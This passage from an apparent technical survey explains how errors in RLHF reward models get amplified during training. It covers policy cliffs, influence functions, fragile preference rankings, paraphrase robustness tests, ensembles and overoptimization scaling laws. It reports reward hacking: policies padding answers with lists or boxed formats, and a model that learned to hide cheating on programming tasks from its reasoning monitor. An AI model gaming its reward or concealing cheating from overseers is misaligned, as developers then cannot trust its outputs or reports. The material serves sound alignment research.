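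When a parameter θ of the reward model changes, the optimal value changes at a rate equal to the average of ∂r/∂θ over the trained policy's answers. Taking this average corresponds to adding up the rates of workshop coefficients that share a cause. Developers can estimate it by sampling answers from the trained policy. A sample from the reference policy gives the rate before training and will contain few examples of a rare exploit.

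### Low average error and high regret

Developers usually test a reward model on existing answers, often from the reference policy, and report its average error, but a low average error does not guarantee that training on the reward model will produce a good policy.

In the example, an error of 1 on an answer with probability 0.001 gives an average error of only 0.001. Now suppose the answer is also harmful, so its true reward is −1 instead of 0, but its learned reward is still 1. The average error is then 0.002, and at β = 0.1 the trained policy's answers are on average about 0.96 worse than the reference model's. A policy's shortfall in true value against the best available policy is its regret, which we called the loss for the workshop.

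Training amplifies the error by changing how often the policy gives each answer. The trained policy gives the overrated answer 957 times as often as the reference policy does, so an error on that answer counts 957 times as much. The formula for π* implies that this factor cannot exceed exp(R/β), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest scores. With R = 1, the limit is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. An average error of 0.001 in testing therefore limits the trained policy's average error to 0.0074 in the first case, but gives almost no assurance in the second.

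A limit on the largest error is much more useful than a limit on the average error. If no score is wrong by more than ε, the reward model overvalues the trained policy by at most ε and undervalues the best policy by at most ε. If the penalty is included for both policies, the regret is therefore at most 2ε.

With a finite number of answers, a low enough average error also limits the largest error, but how low it must be depends on the probability of the rarest answer. At β = 0.05, an answer with a reference probability of one in a billion ends up with a third of the probability if the reward model overrates it by 1. No test on ordinary samples would find that answer. Training would probably not find it either, but that depends on luck and on the training algorithm.

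### Ties and the policy cliff

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) applies the same kind of analysis to policies that choose one token at a time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The value of a token is the expected total discounted reward from choosing that token and then continuing optimally.

These values change continuously with the reward. If no reward changes by more than ε, no value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε when γ is 0.9. The optimal policy is also stable where the best token is unique. If that token's value exceeds every other token's by at least g in every situation, no reward change smaller than g(1 − γ)/2 can alter the policy. This gives a range, in the linear programming sense, over which the optimal policy stays the same.

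The optimal policy can change abruptly at a tie, as Berge's theorem allows. Suppose m tokens are tied for best and the policy chooses among them with equal probability. Xu raises the value of one token by a tiny amount and derives a reward function that produces the new values. This reward function is almost identical to the original, but the optimal policy now always chooses the favoured token. The change moves (m − 1)/m of the probability to that token, which is half for two tokens and 90% for ten.

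The jump costs nothing under the training reward, since the tokens were tied. It matters if they differ in something that the reward omits. Xu gives the example of a reward that counts only the final answer to a mathematics problem, where sound reasoning and an invented justification earn the same. The choice between them then depends on tiny differences in the reward or on chance. Xu proves that a policy trained in this way is strictly worse under the complete reward whenever it could reach a tied alternative that does better on the missing part. (The workshop without its oven had the same kind of fault, except that there the omission changed which plan looked best.)

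Xu's remedy is entropy regularization, a bonus for spreading probability over several tokens. With a weight of α on the bonus, the optimal policy is unique, and if no reward changes by more than ε, the share of probability that moves is at most

ε / (2α(1 − γ)).

A KL penalty has the same smoothing effect, because it equals an entropy bonus plus a fixed adjustment to the scores. For language models, which developers often train without discounting, Xu's limit becomes infinite. Treating each complete answer as one choice avoids this and gives a limit of ε/(2β). At β = 0.1, changing every score by up to 0.01 can move at most 5% of the probability. For changes of up to 1, the limit is above 100%, so it places no restriction on how much probability can move.

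Xu acknowledges that smoothing has a drawback, which is that the penalty applies equally whether or not a high score is correct. At β = 0.5, the penalty held the overrated answer to 0.7%. It would have held that answer to the same 0.7% if the score of 1 had been correct and the answer really had been better than the rest.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar result for training with an automatic checker that makes mistakes. Without a KL penalty, the share of bad answers tends to 0 or 1, with a sharp transition between them. Any positive penalty weight β makes the transition gradual, and the final share falls between 0 and 1.

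### What Xu's experiments show

Xu tested the theory by training a large text-and-image model based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct. The prompts covered safety, human values and general tasks, and each category had its own reward model. Two runs differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model, but the resulting policies differed considerably on safety and human-values benchmarks that were unlike the training data. A third run kept the original reward models but left out about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Its results also differed substantially from those of the first run.

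These results show that training can be sensitive to small changes, but they are weak evidence for jumps at ties. Xu does not say how large the modification to the reward model was, and compares single runs. Random sampling during training also makes runs differ, as Xu notes elsewhere in the paper, so repeated runs with an unchanged reward model would be needed to separate the two effects. The runs also included a small KL penalty. In theory the optimal policy then changes continuously, so the experiment could at most have found a steep slope. (In practice, a steep slope may be just as troublesome.)

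The paper also reinterprets other researchers' results. In one case, developers penalized a model when its written reasoning revealed cheating on programming tasks, and the model learned to cheat without revealing it. Xu sees this as a policy jump but concedes that the size of the change in reward is unknown, which matters because a large change can move the optimum far without any discontinuity. Xu also acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic empirical tests.

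### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain a person's behaviour. It must assume how the two are related, for example that people choose better actions exponentially more often. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how wrong the inferred reward can be if that assumption is slightly wrong.

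The error is measured by comparing how two reward functions rank all possible policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are identical and can be as large as 1. The ordinary distance between the functions' values would be misleading, because a reward function with tiny values is numerically close to its own negative, even though the two rank every pair of policies in opposite order.

Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can cause a large error in the inferred reward, for any behavioural model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward. We can see why from the formula for π*. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, and we observe π* giving one of them 50.1% of the time. At β = 0.1, we would infer that its reward is higher by 0.0004. If its true frequency is 49.9%, we have ranked the two answers the wrong way round.

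A slightly wrong discount factor can also cause a large error in the learned reward. Let Φ be any function of the agent's state. Adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward does not affect the choices of an agent with discount factor γ, because the terms cancel over time. The analyst therefore cannot tell from behaviour whether the reward contains such a term. If the agent's discount factor is 0.99 but the analyst uses 0.98, the terms no longer cancel and 0.01 · Φ is left over. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, so can the error. Skalse and Abate prove that the distance between the true and learned rewards can reach at least 0.5 however close the two discount factors are, and they find the same for small errors in the model of how actions lead to new states.

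These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. Skalse and Abate suggest that the results might improve if analysts could exclude implausible rewards without excluding the true one. The theorems also don't apply directly to reward models trained on comparisons, although the formula for those comparisons relies on a similar assumption about how people choose.

An analyst who misjudges how consistently people choose the better option gets the scale of the rewards wrong but the ranking right. This mistake is harmless by their measure, but the scale matters under a KL penalty. If all the scores are five times too large, training with β = 0.5 gives the same policy as correct scores with β = 0.1. In the example, that alone would raise the probability of the overrated answer from 0.007 to 0.957.

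## Which data and wordings a learned reward depends on

In the workshop, the wrong profit for C was one entry in a record, so an analyst who doubted it could check it directly. A reward model has no such entry, because its scores come from millions or billions of parameters learned from thousands of human choices between answers. A developer who wants to know why a reward model overrates bulleted lists has to find out which choices produced the high scores, or which features of the wording change them. Researchers have built tests for both. Some of these tests can identify an error that a policy would exploit during training, while others show only that the scores are fragile.

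### Fitting scores to choices

The formula given earlier for the probability that one answer beats another is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparisons. To fit it, training looks for the parameters that minimize the loss

Σ −log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), so each σ is the predicted probability of the recorded choice, and the sum runs over all recorded comparisons. A comparison adds almost nothing to the loss if the model confidently predicts the recorded choice, and a lot if the choice contradicts the prediction.

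Suppose raters compare a bulleted answer with a plain one ten times and choose the bulleted one seven times. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed 70%, so the bulleted answer scores log(7/3) = 0.85 higher than the plain one. If one of the seven votes was meant for the plain answer, the correct difference is log(6/4) = 0.41. At β = 0.1, that mistaken vote multiplies the trained policy's odds of giving the bulleted answer by 83.

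Each vote pushes the gap between the two scores in its favor by 1 minus the predicted probability of that vote. At the optimum, the seven votes for the bulleted answer push by 0.3 each and the three votes for the plain answer push back by 0.7 each, so both sides total 2.1. The less probable votes therefore have the most influence per vote, whether or not they are mistakes.

### Influence functions

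An influence function estimates how the fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less, without training the model again. Let ℓₖ be the loss on example k, and give example i a small extra weight ε. The parameters θ now minimize

(1/n) Σ ℓₖ(θ) + ε ℓᵢ(θ).

At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

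H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓᵢ = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. For any quantity f that depends on the parameters, such as the score of one answer, the chain rule gives the rate at which f changes with ε as −∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. Removing the example means setting ε to −1/n.

In the ten-vote example, the only parameter is the difference in scores, and H is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The gradient of a vote for the plain answer is 0.7, so the estimated increase in the difference from removing that vote is 0.7/(10 × 0.21) = 0.33. The exact increase is log(7/2) − log(7/3) = 0.41. With 700 votes against 300, the estimate for a single vote is within 0.2% of the exact change. The estimate gets worse as we remove a larger share of the data. For removing all three votes for the plain answer, the estimated increase is 1, but the difference becomes infinite because all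 the remaining votes are for the other answer.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and curves upward in every direction around it. A deep network's loss does not have this shape, and training usually stops before reaching a minimum. The Hessian is also far too large to invert. Even for a modest training run that adjusts 42 million parameters, it has almost 2 quadrillion entries.

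### Tracing a bias to its labels

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used an approximation that needs less computation and replaces the inverse Hessian with products of gradients. They trained a reward model based on Meta's open language model Llama-3-8B on 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. They reversed 6.56% of the labels in one version of the data so that the longer answer won, and 4.17% in another so that the more flattering answer won.

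To find the reversed labels, they computed how much each training example raised the loss on a separate validation set. For length bias, this set contained 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was also concise. An example that makes the model worse at these comparisons probably favours length for its own sake. The method ranked a reversed label above an untouched one about 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Guessing would give 50%, and other methods that score each example reached about 60%.

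The method also found errors that nobody had planted. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 labels it flagged most strongly for length bias in the original dataset to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. Rechecking those flagged labels would therefore uncover more than three times as many mistakes as rechecking the same number at random. The reviewers agreed with 38 of the flagged labels and considered the other 15 pairs ties, so automatically reversing every flagged label would make many correct labels wrong.

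Labels can also share a cause, just as the workshop's two labour times both depend on the same packing step. Min and colleagues simulated a labeller who gave the wrong weights to qualities such as correctness and verbosity when judging 8,218 pairs. They used influence scores from 432 pairs labelled by a simulated expert to correct those weights. Agreement with the expert rose by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%.

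Min and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case error of their approximation grows with the square of the number of parameters in each layer. They could not measure the actual error because the exact calculation is infeasible for a model of this size. Their detection results show that the ranking of examples is useful, but they do not show that the estimated changes are accurate.

What the method can find depends on the validation set. As few as 50 comparisons were enough, but with comparisons from a different dataset the detection rate fell from 80% to 62%. The developer has to suspect a bias before collecting comparisons that expose it. If a trained policy has already begun to pad its answers, influence functions can help trace the padding to particular labels, but they are much less useful for discovering an exploit that nobody has thought of. The experiments tested only the reward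 model, so they don't show whether correcting the flagged labels would have changed a policy.

### The few votes that decide a ranking

Influence functions can also show how little data we would have to remove to reverse a conclusion. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) introduced this test in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. They found that removing less than 1% of the sample could reverse some high-profile results in economics, even when the standard errors were small.

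A result with a small standard error can still depend on a small fraction of the data, because the standard error measures how much the result would vary between random samples. Suppose a bulleted answer beats a plain one in 510,000 of a million comparisons. Its lead over an even split is 20 standard errors, too large to plausibly be due to chance. Yet removing 20,001 of its wins, about 2% of the data, puts the plain answer ahead. More data would shrink the standard error but leave this percentage almost unchanged.

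Trying every subset would take far too long. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?*, describe a shortcut that computes each data point's influence on the conclusion, sorts the points by influence, and adds up the influences from the top until the total is large enough to reverse the conclusion. The estimate is most accurate for small subsets. In the ten-vote example, it predicts that we must remove six votes to put the plain answer ahead, but five are enough.

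Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the test to public rankings of language models. The best known of these is Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into one score per language model. For each close pair in the ranking, Huang and colleagues found the most influential votes, removed them and refitted all the scores. Refitting confirmed every reversal they report, but the search can miss some. The table shows how many votes they had to remove to change which model ranked first.

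| Ranking | Judges | Comparisons removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball (NBA) | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

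In both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes, a version of GPT-4 lost to a model ranked more than 40 places lower. This fits the rule that surprising votes have the most influence. Another language model reviewed the two votes and labeled them atypical of user preferences, but that does not prove that either was a mistake.

When Huang and colleagues instead removed 1% of the votes at random, the leader of Chatbot Arena kept first place in 77 of 100 trials, and the leaders of the other rankings kept first place every time. They suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. MT-bench also includes only six models, so wider gaps between neighbouring models could explain part of the difference.

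Two votes can reverse the order of the two leading models only if their scores are almost the same. The reversal hardly matters to someone choosing between those models, just as the workshop loses little from a wrong plan near a breakpoint.

This experiment tested a ranking, not a trained policy. Developers fit reward models with the same formula, so the test could in principle also apply to them. Refitting a few dozen scores is quick (a check on about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer), but an exact check of a reward model would require retraining it and then the policy to see whether the policy's behaviour changed. For now, the test provides evidence of general fragility and a short list of votes to inspect.

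### Near-certain preferences

A reward model also has to predict choices between answers that no rater has compared. Suppose the data contain comparisons of X with Z and of Z with Y, but none of X with Y. Score differences add up, and in the Bradley–Terry model a score difference is the logarithm of the odds of winning, so the odds multiply:

odds(X beats Y) = odds(X beats Z) × odds(Z beats Y).

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that predictions made from known preferences can be extremely sensitive when those preferences are close to certain. In its example, Z beats Y 2% of the time, and X beats Z about 99% of the time.

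| X beats Z | Score of X minus score of Z | Predicted: X beats Y |
|---|---|---|
| 98.01% | 3.9 | 50% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 99.5% |

(The paper prints 96% instead of the 99.5% that its formula gives.) Around the middle row, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the first column shifts the prediction by about 2.2 points. In general, the prediction shifts at a rate of p(1 − p)/(q(1 − q)), where q is the probability that X beats Z and p is the probability that X beats Y. This rate is large when q is close to 0 or 1 and p is not.

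The middle column matters more for training, because training optimizes the policy for scores rather than predicted votes. The first and last rows differ by less than 2 percentage points on the comparison that raters made, but by 5.3 in the score. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.5, that difference changes the odds of X against Z by a factor of about 41,000. The usual accuracy test only counts how often the better answer gets the higher score, so the two models would do equally well on this pair.

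The data may not determine the score. If X wins all 100 of its comparisons with Z, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. The fitted gap then depends on when training stops, or on how strongly the developer penalizes large scores.

How often this matters depends on the preferences in the data. Xu and Kankanhalli's formula for the sensitive region implies that, if both known probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a change in one of them would change the prediction by more than twice as much in about 7% of cases and by more than ten times as much in 0.3%. Such cases would be more common in real datasets with many near-certain preferences.

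Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in a trained language model. They used direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on comparisons of dogs, cats and birds as pets. The first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons, and the share in which the second beat the third varied from 0 to 100%. No example compared the first with the third. Comparatively small changes in the data shifted how often the model chose one animal over another from almost never to almost always. However, some of these shifts occurred where the theory did not predict them, possibly because the model already favored some animals before this training.

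The experiment shows that a trained policy's choices can be as unstable as the formula suggests, at least in a toy problem. It doesn't show the policy exploiting an error, because there was no correct preference between the animals. Developers can use the formula to find scores with weak support and collect direct comparisons for them. Xu and Kankanhalli also calculate that asking raters to rank three or more answers at once makes the predictions less sensitive, though it costs more.

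### Rewording the answer

Another way to test a reward model is to keep the training data fixed and change the text it scores. If two versions of an answer mean the same thing, a good reward model should give them similar scores.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of changes to an existing benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. Some changes used fixed templates, such as putting quotation marks around the text. Others imitated ordinary noise, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and some targeted code, mathematics or safety. They tested ten leading reward models, seven that output a score and three that name the better answer in text. Since a change can make an answer slightly worse in style, they mostly altered both answers in the same way and checked whether the model still preferred the better one.

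All seven scoring models became less accurate when the text was changed, and under some changes they did worse than chance. The model that was most accurate on the original text lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

The mathematics result shows a particular error most clearly. In the original benchmark, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every wrong one under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the reward models' accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%, so the models had scored solutions partly on the box and not only on the mathematics. A policy could exploit this by boxing every answer, right or wrong. The harm might be limited, because once every answer is boxed, the format no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

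They then trained their own reward model with an extra penalty on the squared difference between its scores for an answer and a paraphrase of that answer. The model also became more robust to changes it had not seen in training.

| Type of prompt | Standard model: original text | Standard model: changed text | Penalized model: original text | Penalized model: changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
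| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On the original text, the penalized model looks worse in every row. A developer who relied on the standard benchmark would have rejected it.

Wu and colleagues also tested optimizing against the two models. For each prompt, they had a language model generate 64 answers and selected the one that the reward model scored highest. The optimizer's curse applies to this selection. They also trained a language model on the selected answers. A separate language model, acting as judge, preferred the results from the penalized reward model to those from the standard one in up to 59% of cases. Part of this gain may come from the penalized model's additional paraphrased training data.

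This is better evidence of practical value than the other tests in this section provide, because fixing the weakness improved the optimization's output. It doesn't show which of the 28 weaknesses caused the harm. Some of them, such as encoding the prompt in a simple cipher, have little to do with anything a policy would write. A reward model could also pass the test by being consistently wrong. If it overrated flattery equally in every phrasing, it would pass, and a policy could still exploit it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the benchmark to compare reward models trained for robustness.

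### Scoring every possible word

A developer can list every possible one-token answer, but not every 100-token answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Their prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, and they scored every token in each model's vocabulary (about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the model) as the reply. For one-token replies to that question, the resulting list of scores is as complete as a list of reduced costs for every unused product in the workshop.

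The reward models disagreed widely. One gave some of its highest scores to "love" and "wonder", while another from the same developer put "freedom" first. Several of the patterns look like errors:

- Most of the models gave higher scores to more frequent words. After the researchers allowed for how positive each word was, the effect remained in five of the ten models for this question, and in eight when they asked for the worst thing ever.
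- Some noncommittal replies, such as "depends", scored well for both the best thing and the worst thing.
- Words for minority groups were among the lowest-scoring replies in some models. In a separate comparison with a website where volunteers rank about 7,500 items, the volunteers put "Black people" near 200th place, while the models put it near 6,600th on average.

The website's users are not a representative sample, so their ranking is only a rough standard for judging the reward models. The first two patterns can be judged without it, because being common does not make a word a better answer.

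They are also the patterns a policy could most easily exploit. Common words already have a high probability in the reference model, so a small overestimate of their reward can make them dominant, as with the bulleted lists. Christian and colleagues suggest that this bias may contribute to the generic style of many language models. A policy could just as easily exploit a reply that scores well whatever the question.

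For longer replies, they used a search algorithm that swaps one token at a time to raise the score. In one reward model, "LOVE" was among the best single tokens with a score of 4.6, but the search found that "LIFE." with formatting asterisks in front of it scored 9.4. Many other high-scoring strings were ungrammatical or full of emojis. These are errors in the reward, but a reference model would almost never produce such strings, so they might never appear in training.

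The search can find candidate errors that nobody already suspects, which influence functions cannot do. But it covers only very short replies to a handful of questions, and a person still has to recognize which high scores are undeserved. Christian and colleagues write that it is still unclear how these biases interact with the reference model and the KL penalty during training. To find out, someone would have to train a policy on one of these reward models and judge its answers by some other standard.

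## Testing a trained policy against other rewards

After training, a developer can hold the policy fixed and score its answers with a reward that was not used in training. This corresponds to evaluating a fixed plan under other data. In the earlier example of one overrated answer, with β at 0.1, a second reward model without the error would give the trained policy an average score of 0 instead of 0.957, which would reveal the problem, but a second model with the same error would give 0.957 again.

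### Five reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five on identical data. The members differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Coste and colleagues used a larger, 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, so the true score of every answer was known. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

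They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. They then used best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, with n up to 12,500. With noisy labels, all three combinations improved the true score by up to about 75% over a single reward model (the abstract says 70%). Optimizing the average still made answers worse after a certain point, but optimizing the lowest score or the variance-penalized average did not. In reinforcement learning, these two methods also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of β = 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

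Disagreement among the members worked as a warning in this setup. When the policy maximized the average score under noisy labels, the variance among the five members' scores grew about 2.5 times during training. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human judgments for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They also varied the pretraining, in which a model learns from general text before being fine-tuned to score answers. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

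The 25 models scored similarly on ordinary tests. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining as the selecting model rated its choices higher than other models did, so they evidently shared some of its errors.

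Ensembles did better when their members had different pretraining. According to a larger reward model, summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat those of the unoptimized policy 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found five ways in which trained policies exploited the whole ensemble. On the helpfulness task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%. In the human preference data it was about 8%, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. All the ensemble's members rated these changes as improvements, so the exploitation could not be detected from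 disagreement among them.

A small error in the reward could have a large effect, as in the earlier example of an overrated style. At β = 0.1, overrating lists by 0.24 would raise their share from 8% to 50%.

Ensemble members trained on the same comparisons tend to pick up the same accidental patterns. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse answers but underestimate it far from their training data. Optimization can move a policy far from that data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

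Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why more members may not help. Suppose member j's score is q + c + uⱼ, where q is the true quality, c is an error common to all members and uⱼ is an independent error of its own. With J members,

- the error of the average score has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J;
- the expected disagreement is Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

The common error c appears only in the first line. If Var(c) and Var(u) are both 0.5, an ensemble of five has an error variance of 0.6, and an infinitely large one still has 0.5. If Var(c) rose to 5, the answers would be far less reliable but the disagreement would stay the same. In tests with real models, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

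Adding any quantity h to the true quality of each answer and subtracting it from the common error leaves every member's score unchanged. The same scores can therefore come from a good answer or from a bad one that every member overrates. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from outside the ensemble, just as the accounts were needed to show that C earned 2.5.

Averaging several judges' scores still helps somewhat. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model generate 32 solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems, then checked the selected solutions against the known answers. An ensemble of five judges picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). No more elaborate way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. Only 3% of the generated solutions were correct, so these differences may not carry over to stronger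 models.

### Newer uncertainty estimates

*RewardUQ* (2026) makes a more careful comparison of ensembles and Bayesian methods that give each score a margin of error. A ranking of two answers counts as confident if their intervals do not overlap, and the most dangerous result is a confident ranking that is wrong. The size of the reward model and the model it started from had the largest effect on the results. The paper suggests that most earlier studies would have done better to start from a model already tuned for scoring.

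That advice may conflict with the need for diversity. Five members that start from the same good reward model may each be more accurate, but they also inherit its errors. *RewardUQ* measures accuracy and calibration on recorded comparisons, so its results do not show how the estimates behave once a policy produces answers unlike those in the comparisons.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses that weakness in best-of-n selection. Its method subtracts a penalty from each answer's score, which should be small for typical answers from the policy and large for unusual ones. This can catch an answer that all the members overrate if the answer is unusual. An overrated style that is common, such as lists, might escape the penalty, and an excellent but unusual answer would lose points.

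*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports the largest improvement, with up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the designers wanted). Its method combines ensemble disagreement with disagreement among human annotators. The experiments used simple decision problems and simulated physical control, so they are weak evidence about language models.

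Theory also supports averaging reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a learned reward is close enough to the true one on the base model's answers, the gains from optimizing it carry over to the true reward. An average of many reward models gets close to the true reward only if their errors cancel. The newer methods estimate uncertainty better, but errors that the models share still limit them.

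### A score that rises while quality falls

Scoring a policy at several stages of training is a kind of parametric analysis in which the parameter is the amount of optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained and tested smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with both the smaller models and the gold model.

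The training score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score closely followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n selection;
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b differ between the two methods, and b generally shrinks as the reward model gets larger. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

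For best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The curve is flat near the peak, so overshooting the distance by 20% loses only 4% of the maximum gain. Since the KL divergence is d², it has to quadruple from its value at the peak before the gain disappears. If the peak is at a divergence of 4, n would have to rise from about 150 to about 24 million, which is too many samples to generate by accident. Reinforcement learning reaches large divergences much more easily, although it also needs more divergence for the same gain.

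The workshop example gives a crude version of this curve. C's recorded profit stays at 4 and its true profit at 2.5 while the labour hours increase from zero. Up to 4 hours, the best plan makes only A, and both the forecast and the true profit rise by 5 per hour. C then enters the plan, and from 4 to 8 hours the forecast rises from 20 to 32 while the true profit stays at 20. If C's true profit were 2, the total true profit would fall to 16 over the same range.

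In the workshop, the forecast and the true profit start to diverge at a breakpoint, where the shadow price of labour drops from 5 to 3. That drop looks like ordinary diminishing returns. The policy, by contrast, changes gradually, so the peak in its gold score is not a breakpoint, and nothing in the training score shows where the peak occurs.

A developer therefore needs a better judge than the reward being tested to find the peak. Gao and colleagues had one because their gold model defined the truth. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the same policies with two models, and the one trained on the same preference data as the reward models revealed less reward hacking than the independent one. A judge from another model family is not necessarily right either. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges and found that the judges' rankings correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on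 open-ended prompts.

### How much optimization the data can support

Later work found similar curves in methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted well. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for that formula.

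Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but had no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the average gain is at most

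σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is 8.7. Raising K beyond 8.7 cannot raise this ceiling and may let the policy exploit errors. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling by only 12%. The ceiling exists because the comparisons carry no information about answers they don't include, and because the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

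Aouad and colleagues tested the general form of the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. The rule explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the gold score. The gold scores again came from a model rather than people. The ceiling also does not predict how far quality falls when a developer goes past it.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) asks how badly a policy could do under any reward that has a given correlation with the training reward. We can work this out for a simple case. Suppose the training scores are normally distributed under the reference policy, the true reward has a correlation of 0.8 with them, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If KL-penalized training raises the average training score by m, the worst possible change in the true reward is

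0.8m − 0.6 · √(exp(m²) − 1 − m²).

| Gain in training score | Worst-case change in true reward |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.29 |
| 0.75 | +0.34 |
| 1.00 | +0.29 |
| 1.50 | −0.30 |

The guarantee rises and then falls because a high correlation on the reference policy's answers, like a low average error, still allows large errors on rare answers. If the true correlation is below 0.8, the worst case is worse.

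### Abrupt changes as agents become more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the agent's capability instead of the amount of optimization. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, managing blood glucose and playing a video game. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by factors of 100 to 10,000.

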